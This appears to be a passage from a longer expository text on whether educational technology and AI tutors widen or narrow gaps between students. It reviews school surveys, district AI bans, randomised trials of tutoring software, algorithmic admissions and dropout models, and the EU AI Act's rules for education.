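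Teachers treated these skills very differently, most clearly in their responses to the building game Minecraft. At Heathcliff Academy, a private school with mostly wealthy White students, teachers compared the game to architecture and project management, and let some students hand in Minecraft projects in place of ordinary assignments. At César Chávez Middle School, with mostly working-class Latino students, teachers considered the game harmless but irrelevant. They taught basic coding, website-making and word processing, which they expected their students to need in future jobs. At Sheldon Junior High, whose students were mostly middle-class and Asian American, some teachers called such games "garbage". They confiscated devices, gave detentions for playing, and monitored students' accounts for signs of it.

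By eighth grade the students had adjusted. Those at Heathcliff presented themselves online with college admissions officers in mind, those at Chávez made things for their friends, and those at Sheldon locked or hid their accounts so that teachers wouldn't find them.

This is a variation on Bourdieu's cultural capital, because the children arrived with similar skills but teachers treated those skills as an asset only at the wealthy school.

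Rafalow attributes this to racial stereotypes and workplace culture, not simply to class prejudice. The teachers, most of them White, held two stereotypes of each group. They described Latino students as either hard-working immigrants or future gang members, and Asian American students as either model minorities or ruthless hackers. Which stereotype they acted on depended on where they worked. At Chávez, where staff got on like a family, teachers saw Latino students as hard-working immigrants. At Sheldon, where staff distrusted one another, they saw students as threats. Teachers had no such stereotypes of White students, whom they described as individuals.

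The explanation fits the three schools, but comparing them can't test it because they differed in race, income, sector and staff relations all at once. The harshest school was the middle-class one, not the poorest, so any pattern doesn't simply follow income. Biola (2022), in *Review of Digital divisions*, found the book persuasive overall but thought it portrayed each teaching staff too broadly. He also objected that the book recommends more digital play at school without discussing Rafalow's job at Google as a possible conflict of interest. This objection applies more to the recommendation than to what Rafalow saw in classrooms.

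Even here, the software was not quite the same everywhere. Sheldon's managers, like McCormick when he bought his moulding machines, chose technology to serve their own purposes. They picked laptops and cloud software that made students easy to watch, and decided against interactive whiteboards because they wanted teachers to walk round the room.

### A survey of American principals

General-purpose AI tools are more like Minecraft than like Strobe Maths, since a chatbot can write a student's essay or quiz her on it. How students use these tools depends a good deal on what the school teaches, allows and supervises. For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American principals between December 2025 and February 2026 to find out how much schools do.

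Only 6% of principals said their teachers were using generative AI by June 2022, compared with 90% by June 2025. Training and policies had not kept up. By June 2025, 64% of schools had given staff any AI training, 58% had no written AI policy, and about three-quarters had no licence for an AI tutoring product. Teachers used AI mostly for paperwork and planning, and students used it mostly for homework and essays. In 88% of schools, it never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching.

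Campos and Singleton call the surrounding arrangements "integration" and measure them with an index of seven parts:

- a written AI policy, with more credit if it covers several topics
- encouragement of student use, with clear rules
- how early teachers began to use AI
- how many tasks the principal uses AI for
- whether the principal expects extensive use within three years
- a licence for an AI tutoring product
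- staff training

They put each part on a common scale, average them, and express the result in standard deviations (SD).

Schools with more disadvantaged students scored slightly lower on the index. Scores were 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations (SD) lower for each SD of disadvantage, depending on whether disadvantage was measured by subsidised lunches, test scores or neighbourhood income. A school where 80% of students qualify for subsidised lunches scores an estimated 0.18 SD lower than one where 30% do, which would put it around the 43rd percentile if the other school were at the median.

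The gaps between types of school were larger. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, had done less than ordinary public schools, scoring 0.23 to 0.33 SD lower. Private schools, which charge fees, had done less still, scoring 0.39 to 0.44 SD lower than ordinary public schools.

Principals who believed AI had improved learning ran schools that scored half an SD higher, and schools with an enthusiastic teacher to lead the way scored about 0.2 SD higher. But these advantages were not concentrated in better-off schools, and controlling for them left the gaps between richer and poorer schools about as wide. When Campos and Singleton controlled for district size, the disadvantage gap between public schools shrank from about 0.11 to 0.07 SD. Adding spending per pupil made little further difference.

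District size probably matters for the same reason that farm size mattered to tomato growers, which is that larger operations can spread fixed work more widely. A district has to write its AI policy and vet a product only once, whether it has three schools or a hundred. The remaining two-thirds of the gap is unexplained.

The low response rate is a serious weakness. Campos and Singleton invited about 73,000 principals, and fewer than 2% answered. They weighted the answers to match American schools on income, race and type. They also offered money to some principals at random, which raised responses by 35% to 47%, and found similar gaps among those with and without the offer. But even the groups offered more money replied at a rate of about 2%, so this comparison is weak evidence about the principals who never answered. Only 87 charter schools and 143 private schools took part.

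The index also mixes careful use with enthusiasm. A school gains points if its principal uses ChatGPT to prepare for meetings, and loses them if it has thought hard about chatbots and decided its students shouldn't use them. Campos and Singleton say that differences may reflect schools' priorities as well as their constraints, and they leave open whether gaps in integration lead to gaps in achievement. The private schools' low scores are a good reason for caution, because few people would assume they came from a lack of money.

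### New York and Los Angeles pull back

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States chose to integrate less technology into their schools. New York's one-year ban up to eighth grade applies to any software that puts generative AI in front of students, and affects two-thirds of the system. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) explains that children need teachers and human connection, and should work through hard problems on their own. The city also bans companion chatbots for students of every age. High school students get two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what can go wrong with it. At most 50,000 of them will try one of five products in supervised pilots, mostly for under an hour a week.

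Teachers in New York City's public schools may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a grade, according to the school system's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Students with disabilities and English learners keep the tools they need.

Los Angeles went further in one respect, by including high schools. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*, reported that the district had blocked generative AI on its laptops and tablets for about 378,000 students. Before the block, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had taken a lesson in digital citizenship and read the district's rules, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The block applies to students' own devices only when they sign in with a district account, so they can still use AI for schoolwork at home if they don't.

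The blocking software in Los Angeles can also record, to the second, how long students spend on each app, and the district plans to show the figures to parents and teachers. The district limits screen time, so adults there will use the figures to check whether children are online too much, whereas teachers at Draymoor used a count of minutes to check whether children were online enough.

Both districts have restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, and both were moving away from their bans by the following summer (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). This time organised parents and teachers have pushed for the restrictions. New York's draft rules in March would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers, and the chancellor withdrew them after protests.

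### Whether less AI is a loss

If integration is good for students, Campos and Singleton have found a small disadvantage for poor schools, and New York's bans have just created a larger one for its own schools. An elementary school there no longer earns points for encouraging student use or for having an AI tutor, though it could gain some for having a detailed policy. The principals answered the survey before the bans, so a new one might find a smaller advantage for schools in big districts.

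Supporters of the bans don't accept the premise. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Education Week that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that its need for large amounts of data threatens their privacy. She would still rather let schools and communities decide than have one rule for a huge district. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with gains from some AI tutors and signs of weaker critical thinking when students write essays with AI.

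Some well-off parents seem to agree with the sceptics. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that parents in Lower Merion, a rich suburb of Philadelphia, had petitioned for the right to keep their children off digital devices at school, which the district said was impossible. Fresno, California, was spending $4 million a year repairing and replacing laptops, and told its 40,000 elementary students to return the ones they took home, partly to save money. Children in both places might end up with less technology, but only the Lower Merion parents were asking for it.

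What a ban does to inequality also depends on what students do when they can't use AI at school. Suppose that 20 hours a year with a chatbot raise a student's score by two points if an adult guides the work, and by nothing if nobody does. Here are two invented cases:

| | Hill School | Dock School | Gap from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Hill's teachers have training: before a ban | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After a ban, with no use at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
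| Both schools' teachers have training: before a ban | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After a ban, with the same use at home and only Hill's parents able to guide it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The ban removes a gap if only Hill's teachers have training, though no student learns more than before. If teachers at both schools have it, the ban creates a gap by moving work from school to home, where help is less equal. The survey weakly suggests a mix of these two cases, since poorer schools had only slightly less training and support. Work is more likely to move home if the ban covers only school devices. LAist raised a similar concern that the screen-time limits in Los Angeles may have unintended consequences for students with less access to devices outside school.

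The example assumes that guided use helps. If it doesn't, or if unguided use hurts students, schools with less AI have lost little and may have spared theirs some harm. Trials are needed to settle this because a survey of principals can't. Only a quarter of the principals thought AI had already improved learning in their schools, and slightly more thought it hadn't.

A panel of students, parents, teachers and experts is due to report on New York's ban and pilots in April 2027. The city is still working on what it calls a limited evaluation plan, and campaigners told Mills Rodrigo they were worried about the lack of measures for judging the tools. Any high school can apply for a pilot. If the schools with spare staff and keen teachers apply first, as Hill would, good results may be due more to those schools than to the software.

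## What trials show about gaps between students

Wisconsin's rising graduation rate couldn't show whether its warning system worked, because there was no comparison group. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which students, classes or schools get a product. The groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference in scores probably comes from the product. Testing the claim about inequality also requires separate results for disadvantaged students, or at least for those who started with low scores.

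### How software that helps everyone can widen a gap

Suppose a maths program adds 0.30 SD to the score of a student who does all the recommended work, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and that a student who does half the work gets half the gain. In these invented cases, better-off students always do 60% of the work and gain 0.18 SD.

| Work done by disadvantaged students | Effect on them at full use (SD) | Their gain (SD) | Change in the gap (SD) |
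|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 wider |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.06 narrower |
| 45% | 0.40 | 0.18 | none |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 wider |

Every student gains in every case. If a program teaches weaker students better, that can make up for their using it somewhat less, but not for their using it very little. If disadvantaged students did only 20% of the work, the program would need an effect of 0.90 SD on them to keep the gap from changing. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average effect of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD, among the largest of any school intervention.

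In *Evaluating a personalized online learning tool*, Darling-Aduana and Capers (2026) studied i-Ready, an American learning platform. They concluded that such tools work best at 40 to 100 hours a year, with smaller returns after that. They thought that the tools, used this much and with teachers involved, could particularly help students from marginalised groups. Few students use them for anywhere near 40 hours a year.

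### How much students use the software

Khan Academy recommends 30 minutes of practice a week. Its own post about a study of some 200,000 American students, *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, gives the average as 10 to 15 minutes. Two of the study's authors work for Khan Academy, and the others are at Stanford and the University of Toronto, according to Stanford (2026).

According to Oreopoulos and Low, that study estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice a year. Over a 36-week school year, 30 minutes a week would therefore add about 0.085 SD and ten minutes about 0.03 SD. Weaker students seemed to gain less from each hour. Oreopoulos and Low add that when schools merely make a platform available, the students who need help least tend to use it most. For both reasons, optional practice seems likely to widen gaps.

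The strongest results for educational technology products often come from a small minority of heavy users. Laurence Holt, who writes about education technology, called this the "5 percent problem" in 2024. Those students chose to practise a lot, so they might also have done well with a textbook.

Adults can get students to use a program much more. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested supervised Khan Academy sessions in Indian schools. Practice rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, with gains across achievement levels.

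In *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) coached teachers and found gains of 0.12 to 0.22 SD in maths. Nearly all the benefit was in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. The teachers of these classes had believed in the idea from the start, had a clear plan for when practice would happen, and followed up with students who struggled. A school with two vacancies in its maths department, like the invented Dock School, would find that hard to copy.

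### Mindspark in Delhi

The best-known trial in which software helped poor students took place in Delhi in 2015 and 2016. It tested Mindspark, an Indian program that assesses what each child knows and sets work at that level, even if it is several grades below the child's class. Children from government schools could use it at after-school centres. They spent about half of each session on the software and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. The sample was 619 students, according to *Disrupting Education*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty. A lottery decided who got a free place.

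*Disrupting Education* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) found that after four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than lottery losers. It estimated that a child who attended for 90 days would gain 0.6 SD in maths. The absolute gains were similar for all students, but weaker students gained much more relative to what they would otherwise have learned.

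An invented example shows how a program can give weak students a greater relative gain without closing the gap between them and strong students. Without Mindspark, a strong student learns 0.30 SD over the months of the trial and a weak one only 0.05, because lessons at the official grade level are too hard for the weak student. Mindspark adds 0.37 SD to each. The strong student now learns 0.67 SD, a little over twice as much, and the weak one 0.42, more than eight times as much. But the strong student still pulls ahead by 0.25 SD, the same as without the program.

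Mindspark probably narrowed the gap between the children who got it and better-off children who didn't, since the free places went to children from government schools. This refutes the claim that software in an unequal school system *must* widen gaps. It doesn't show that software alone can narrow them, because the children who won places also got extra teaching time and an adult who noticed whether they turned up. The children with laptops in rural Peru had far less of either.

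### Homework in Maine

A trial of ASSISTments is a useful test of the worry that homework software widens gaps by moving learning out of school. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues published the trial, which covered 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 Maine schools, in 2016. Students did maths homework online, with hints and immediate marking, and their teachers got a report on the class's mistakes before the next lesson. End-of-year standardised test scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools that kept their usual homework, and students with low earlier scores benefited most.

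In Maine, the state already gave every seventh-grader a laptop to take home, so unequal access to a computer could hardly widen the gap. Teachers were also trained to use the reports. A later trial in North Carolina, led by Mingyu Feng, found a smaller gain of about 0.10 SD on the state maths test a year after students had used the platform. The Maine trial suggests that homework software can help weaker students more than stronger ones when everyone has a device and the teacher acts on their answers, but it is weaker evidence about schools that lack both.

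### An AI tutor that students ignored

Developers of newer products promise each student a private tutor. In 2023, Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, a language model that appears beside the exercises and is set up to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutoring program in state-funded schools, over two school years in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

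In a trial in 18 middle schools, researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which already included other maths software in 14 of the schools. Maths scores in the Khanmigo grades rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, at a cost of about $15 per student.

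The students started, on average, about two-thirds of an SD below the norm for their grade. A gain of 0.06 SD would close about a tenth of that gap in a year if classmates outside the sessions gained nothing in that time. The gain is small and uncertain, but it went to students who were behind, because only they attended the sessions where the district used the software.

The AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have contributed little to the result, since estimates of the benefit of Khan Academy without a tutor would predict much the same. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were just numbers, clicks on a suggested prompt, or "idk".

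Khan Academy built its belief in guiding questions into its tutor, but most students didn't ask the tutor anything, so its questions had little chance to change how they worked. In January 2026 the company made the tutor open by default, and the share of exercise sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change.

Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in the effect by starting score or type of student, but their margins of error rule out only large differences. Most trials have this problem. Suppose researchers randomise 1,000 students and then compare the effect on the weaker half with that on the stronger half. Each half has only 500 students, so its estimate is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the overall one. The difference between the halves combines the uncertainty in both estimates, which makes it about twice as uncertain as the overall effect. To measure a change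 in the gap as precisely as they measured the overall effect, the researchers would need 4,000 students.

### Three right in a row, tested

Another trial in the same district, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of an AI tutor separately from the rest of the software. It randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to use a practice program called NUMI with or without the tutor. Independently of that assignment, half of the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, much like the rule in the invented maths platform. All students took a short test about a week later.

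On the first exercise, the rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row by 28.7 percentage points. A funder who had agreed to count skills mastered would have recorded this as a success, but on its own the rule produced no clear gain on the later test.

The AI tutor slowed students down, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next question right. Students who had both the tutor and the rule against skipping ahead scored about three points higher on the later question about the first exercise than students who had only the rule, though the evidence for that difference is borderline. The result fits the idea that students use a tutor more productively when they can't skip ahead, but it doesn't show whether weaker students benefit more.

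### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

One recent trial, reported by the tool's builder, found a clear difference by students' starting scores. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and gives few answers. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Half of the classes in each school and grade used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on shared devices, and a teacher led a discussion afterwards. An outside organisation wrote the tests.

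Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 SD more than in the others, although the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.49. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD by which a student's maths was stronger at the start. So for three students in the same class:

| Starting maths score | Estimated gain from the program |
|---|---|
| One SD below average | 0.06 SD |
| Average | 0.26 SD |
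| One SD above average | 0.45 SD |

According to attendance records, 69% of students got at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, and the average class got about 15. Low use can't easily explain the pattern, since even weak students spent many hours with the program. They apparently learned less from that time. Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading skills, poor digital skills and low motivation held them back.

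The trial reported results by earlier maths score, not by family income, so its effect on the income gap is unknown. As a rough guess, if poorer students in a school started 0.5 SD behind the others and only the starting score mattered, the program would widen that gap by about 0.10 SD. Even the weakest students may have caught up slightly with children in richer countries or in nearby schools without Gemini.

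Google and Fab AI write that tools often widen gaps between students and that their own "ambition is the opposite". On the intention account, then, their product wouldn't embody a preference for strong students. Strong students still benefited more, at least in this first trial, and the finding is more believable because Google and Fab AI would have preferred a different one.

### Tutor or ghostwriter

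Students often use AI without a teacher or a lesson plan. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. These students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterward, and 0.21 higher a week later.

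Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but they had lost their advantage a week later, when they wrote an essay without it. Students chose how to use the tool, so the difference may come from the students rather than how they used it. Still, it suggests how equal access could produce unequal learning, if some students know how to get explanations from a chatbot and others only know how to have it write for them.

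Schools may not spread that knowledge evenly. Donald cites a Royal Society survey in which about 42% of teachers in English schools with many pupils on free school meals said their schools often did not teach AI literacy, compared with 33% in schools with few such pupils. All of Contractor and Reyes's students attended one selective private college, so the trial can't show how younger or poorer students would use the same tool.

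### What the Stanford review found

The best overview of the evidence is a November 2026 review from Stanford by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. Their repository of research on AI in schools held 1,686 papers at the end of June. Only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in their previous review. Most of the new studies were done in colleges, and of the 28 that tested tools for students, five were done in American schools.

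They conclude that the new papers add little on whether AI reduces or reinforces educational inequality. A few of the 52 studies compare groups, and their results are mixed.

| Who took part | What researchers tested | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 286 American middle-school students | Smart glasses that showed teachers which students were struggling | Narrowed between weaker and stronger students |
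| 1,800 American students in schools with many poor families | AI suggestions to human tutors during maths sessions | Students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most |
| 770 Taiwanese high-school students | An AI tutor that chose the order of programming exercises, against a fixed order | Beginners and students in lower-ranked schools gained most |
| University students in Germany and the Netherlands | Unrestricted ChatGPT while learning to program | Widened, as students who knew little at the start fell further behind |
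| 2,816 Turkish students and their teachers | A chatbot that helped teachers plan and prepare | Students of weaker teachers lost ground |

The American tutors and the Turkish teachers both had help from AI tools, but the weaker educators fared very differently in the two studies. The American tool suggested what a tutor might say next to a particular student. The Turkish teachers mostly used theirs to produce materials, which they accepted with few changes. Walker and colleagues think the expertise needed to judge the output may explain the contrast, but say the two studies can't isolate the cause. The glasses and the Taiwanese tutor also made a narrow decision easier and didn't depend on the user's judgement of a long answer. That could explain why some tools narrowed gaps and others widened them, though five studies are too few to be sure.

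A trial can also produce a good average result without measuring gaps between students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 students in five British secondary schools, in which a language model drafted messages that a human tutor checked before sending. It found that these students corrected their mistakes as well as those with a human tutor alone. This is encouraging for schools that can't afford enough tutors, but with so few students, a comparison of richer and poorer ones would have been mostly noise.

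### Older software and disadvantaged pupils

The Education Endowment Foundation's review of edtech, which covers more than AI, found a smaller average effect for disadvantaged pupils. Kempner, who works for the charity, says edtech can be a "gap-widener" but can also narrow gaps, depending on which tools schools choose and how they use them.

An average across many studies is harder to interpret than a single trial. Suppose ten trials report an average effect of 0.20 SD for all pupils, and three of them also report 0.12 for disadvantaged pupils. If those three tested weaker products, all their pupils may have gained only 0.12, in which case the software did not widen the gap. To tell whether software widens the gap, we need to compare richer and poorer pupils in the same trial. The review's finding is a good reason to make that comparison each time, but a weaker reason to assume that poorer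 pupils gained less.

The reviewers also interviewed teachers and others who work with the tools. Accessibility features emerged as a category only when they compared these interviews with the published studies. One example is an e-book that reads out or explains a hard word when a pupil asks. Researchers seem to have tested such features less often than their value to teachers would suggest.

Tes' *On-screen exams could widen disadvantage gap, EEF warns* (2026) reports that the charity also told Ofqual in March that digital exams must not harm disadvantaged students. If poorer students get less practice at typing and working on a screen, their marks would partly reflect that lack of practice.

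### Rules that find students whom people missed

Besides teaching with software, schools use tests and formulas to decide which students get opportunities. A fixed rule can make these decisions more fairly than the people it replaces.

David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district with a programme for gifted children. Until 2005, a child usually got an IQ test only if a parent or teacher suggested it. The district then began giving every second-grader a short reasoning test, and those who scored well took the full IQ test. Card and Giuliano found that, with no change in the admission standard, the share of disadvantaged children placed in the gifted programme rose by 180%. The share rose by 130% among Hispanic children and by 80% among Black children.

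The invented figures below show how referral can hide a group's ability.

| | Better-off children | Poor children |
|---|---|---|
| Would qualify if tested | 60 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 |
| Get a referral and qualify | 45 | 10 |
| Qualify when everyone takes the test | 60 | 30 |

Better-off children are four and a half times as likely as poorer children to get in under referral, and twice as likely when everyone takes the test. Testing everyone removes the part of the gap that came from who was referred but leaves the part that comes from the test, so a critic who thinks the test is unfair would still have reason to object.

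The Florida rule also reflected the values of the policy-makers who wrote it. The normal threshold was an IQ of 130, but the state let districts use 116 for poor children and those still learning English. Universal testing found many children who met the lower threshold but whom nobody had referred. The policy-makers' choice changed who got a place and narrowed a gap. After the recession, the district suspended the testing to save money, and the old disparities returned.

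In one part of the programme, schools filled the empty seats in gifted classes with the highest scorers on the previous year's tests. Card and Giuliano found that Black and Hispanic students who got those seats gained about 0.5 standard deviations in reading and maths, while white students gained little.

Colleges face a similar choice when they decide which new students must take remedial courses, which cost money and usually don't count towards a degree. Many rely on a short placement test. Peter Bergman, Elizabeth Kopko and Julio Rodriguez built an alternative for seven community colleges in New York State that combined test scores with other information, such as high-school grades, to predict whether a student would pass the college-level course. They randomly assigned more than 12,000 students to the old system or the new one.

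The algorithm put more students straight into college-level courses, and pass rates in those courses did not fall. It also narrowed most of the gaps between demographic groups in who got into them. Gándara and colleagues showed that models of this type can make serious errors about Black and Hispanic students, but the colleges' alternative was a test that had been holding back students who could have passed.

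### Scores and the values behind them

A trial can test the inequality claim without testing the origin claim. If a trial of Strobe Maths, the homework platform in the three English schools, showed weaker students catching up by 0.10 SD, that would be good for those students. But it would not show whether they had also learned, like 12-year-old Idris, to treat minutes on a screen as a measure of effort. Researchers would have to measure that separately, and the review of more than 2,100 studies reported by LSE found that the studies mostly measure attainment.

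Educational technology can affect other outcomes differently from exam scores. In the Turkish trial, giving teachers a chatbot left average exam scores unchanged but reduced students' motivation and confidence, though nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI.

In another study from the Stanford review, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. One version gave the answer and an explanation at once, while the other offered encouragement and hints first. Students who got the answer at once scored higher on a later test, but those who got the hints felt more independent and more encouraged. A company that valued independence might reasonably keep the hints, while a school that had bought the product to raise its exam results might reasonably want them removed.

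## Whether different design or purchasing changes the result

Cao and colleagues found that a change of design can alter how much students learn, but it is harder to know whether it can also shrink a gap between groups. Trying the remedies proposed for biased software is one way to find out. Better software should shrink the gap if the software causes it, but if the schools cause it, the gap should stay much the same whatever they buy.

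The results of a redesign are hard to interpret. It can fail because it altered the wrong feature, or appear to work because the school hired more staff at the same time. Researchers have measured what happens when a model leaves out race and how advisers use their own judgement alongside an algorithm, but involving poorer schools in design and requiring bias tests are still mainly proposals.

### Leaving out race and income

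The obvious way to stop a model from treating students differently by race or income is to leave both out of its data. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested this in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, using records from one of the largest public universities in the United States. They built models to predict which new students would not return the following autumn, and tested them on about 14,000 campus students and 7,000 online students who started in 2018. One version included four attributes that the other left out: gender, underrepresented minority status, being in the first generation of one's family to attend college, and high financial need.

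| | Knew the four facts | Didn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Campus students predicted correctly | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Campus dropouts identified | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Online students predicted correctly | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Online dropouts identified | 67.3% | 67.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On campus, both versions also had similar gaps in accuracy between groups. Gándara and colleagues built a fairness condition into their model and found that changing how a model learns can do more than deleting a few facts.

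The four facts may have mattered so little because the gaps at this university were modest. On campus, 17.9% of first-generation students dropped out, compared with 13.5% of other students. When the model included students' group membership, the effect was small and unexpected, with students from groups with higher dropout rates generally moving down the risk ranking. First-generation students on campus fell by an average of 62 places out of about 14,000.

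Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Better-off students | Poor students |
|---|---|---|
| Good school grades | 700 students, 10% drop out | 300 students, 8% drop out |
| Weak school grades | 300 students, 30% drop out | 700 students, 25% drop out |
| All students | 16% drop out | 20% drop out |

A model that uses only grades gives every student with weak grades the same dropout risk, 26.5%. If it also uses income, the risk is 25% for poor students with weak grades and 30% for better-off ones. Poor students still drop out more often overall because more of them have weak grades, but they drop out slightly less often than the grades-only model predicts.

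Yu and colleagues count the smaller gap in risk scores as a slight gain in fairness, and conclude that models should include such facts. Whether the smaller gap helps poor students depends on how the university uses the scores. It helps them if a high score counts against scholarship applicants, but if advisers phone the students with the highest scores, a few poor students will no longer get a call.

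The choice seems to matter more when a college ranks applicants. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compares algorithms that predict applicants' college grades. The algorithm that used race could admit more minority students with no fall in average grades, because measures such as test scores predicted college results differently for Black and white students. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work at a selective American university, where removing race from the ranking made the top of the list less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic quality. Colleges have little room to act on either finding because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

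### Letting people overrule the software

Many schools and colleges rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested how much a model's score influences that person, using 19,545 applications to the same university in 2021–22. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past records. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. On average, seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

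This protects applicants from an unlucky choice of model. It also suggests that a fairer model might change little if officers rely mostly on essays and references. The experiment can't show whether having a score at all affected decisions, because every applicant had one.

Overruling software can narrow or widen a gap, and Lee and colleagues cite an example of each from outside education. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen child welfare calls cut the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. When Kentucky began recommending bail terms based on a risk score, judges overrode the recommendations in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

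The best evidence from education concerns the advisers in the Georgia State University trial, where graduation rates rose. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tested whether these advisers used information unavailable to any algorithm. Among students whose basic records were alike, they checked whether an adviser's choice of action still helped predict how each student did. If it did, the adviser may have known something missing from the records.

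Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, and they made up two-thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes suggest what they knew, such as that one student had a health condition and needed classes close together, and that another had no permanent place to live. Two-thirds may be too high, because an action can pass for other reasons. For example, a student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably already plans to come back.

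Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions where the programme clearly worked. It had cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and advisers in the programme had about 150 students each. An adviser with 1,200 hours a year for students could give each one under two hours with 700 students, or eight hours with 150. Many of the other institutions lost advisers and couldn't keep the number that low. They also struggled to move advising out of separate departments and into one central office.

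All 11 institutions followed the same plan and got different results, which suggests that the institutions affected the results more than the design did. But Schechtman and colleagues did not have the programme's risk scores, so they can't say how much the algorithm contributed. They also don't establish whether the advisers offset any bias in it.

Teachers can also overrule software by rewriting its tasks. ASSISTments, the homework platform in the Maine trial, lets them do this, but the trial compared the whole platform with ordinary homework, so it can't show what the rewriting added.

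### Who takes part in the design

*Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) sets a demanding standard for involving students and communities in design. People from the groups concerned should help set the aims from the start, with fair pay and an equal voice, and be able to say that a project should stop. Asking them to comment on a nearly finished product falls well short of this. The paper warns of "participation-washing", in which designers use a consultation to approve decisions they have already made.

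Involving teachers in design seems likely to help more with problems a company doesn't know about than with problems caused by its incentives. In the invented case of the homework list, the company could have paid for a substitute so that a teacher from Dock School could join the early tests. She could have explained that some students do no homework because they have no computer, and the company might have given teachers a way to record that. She could have done much less about the grant that rewards the company for counting mastered skills, because the company already knew about it.

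The smart glasses in the Stanford review are encouraging because they narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed them with teachers. But the trial did not compare them with glasses that engineers had designed alone, so the gain may have come more from the idea of the glasses than from the teachers' involvement. Involving teachers also does not necessarily mean involving poor schools. The Gates Foundation's promised tests in low-income schools could provide better evidence if its evaluators check whether those schools' requests changed the product.

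### Bias tests in law and contracts

A law or contract can make a company look for bias before anyone complains. The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on uses of AI that it calls high-risk, and *Annex III* of the Act lists four in education. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of what falls inside and outside them:

| High-risk use | Inside the rules | Outside the rules |
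|---|---|---|
| Admitting students or assigning them to schools | Software that assigns children to public schools | A chatbot that explains how to apply |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Marking tests that count towards a final grade | Pronunciation feedback that teachers don't use for grades |
| Assessing what level of education suits a student | Software that recommends a beginner or advanced class to teachers | Course suggestions for students' own use |
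| Detecting cheating in tests | Cameras and software that watch exam candidates | A plagiarism checker for homework |

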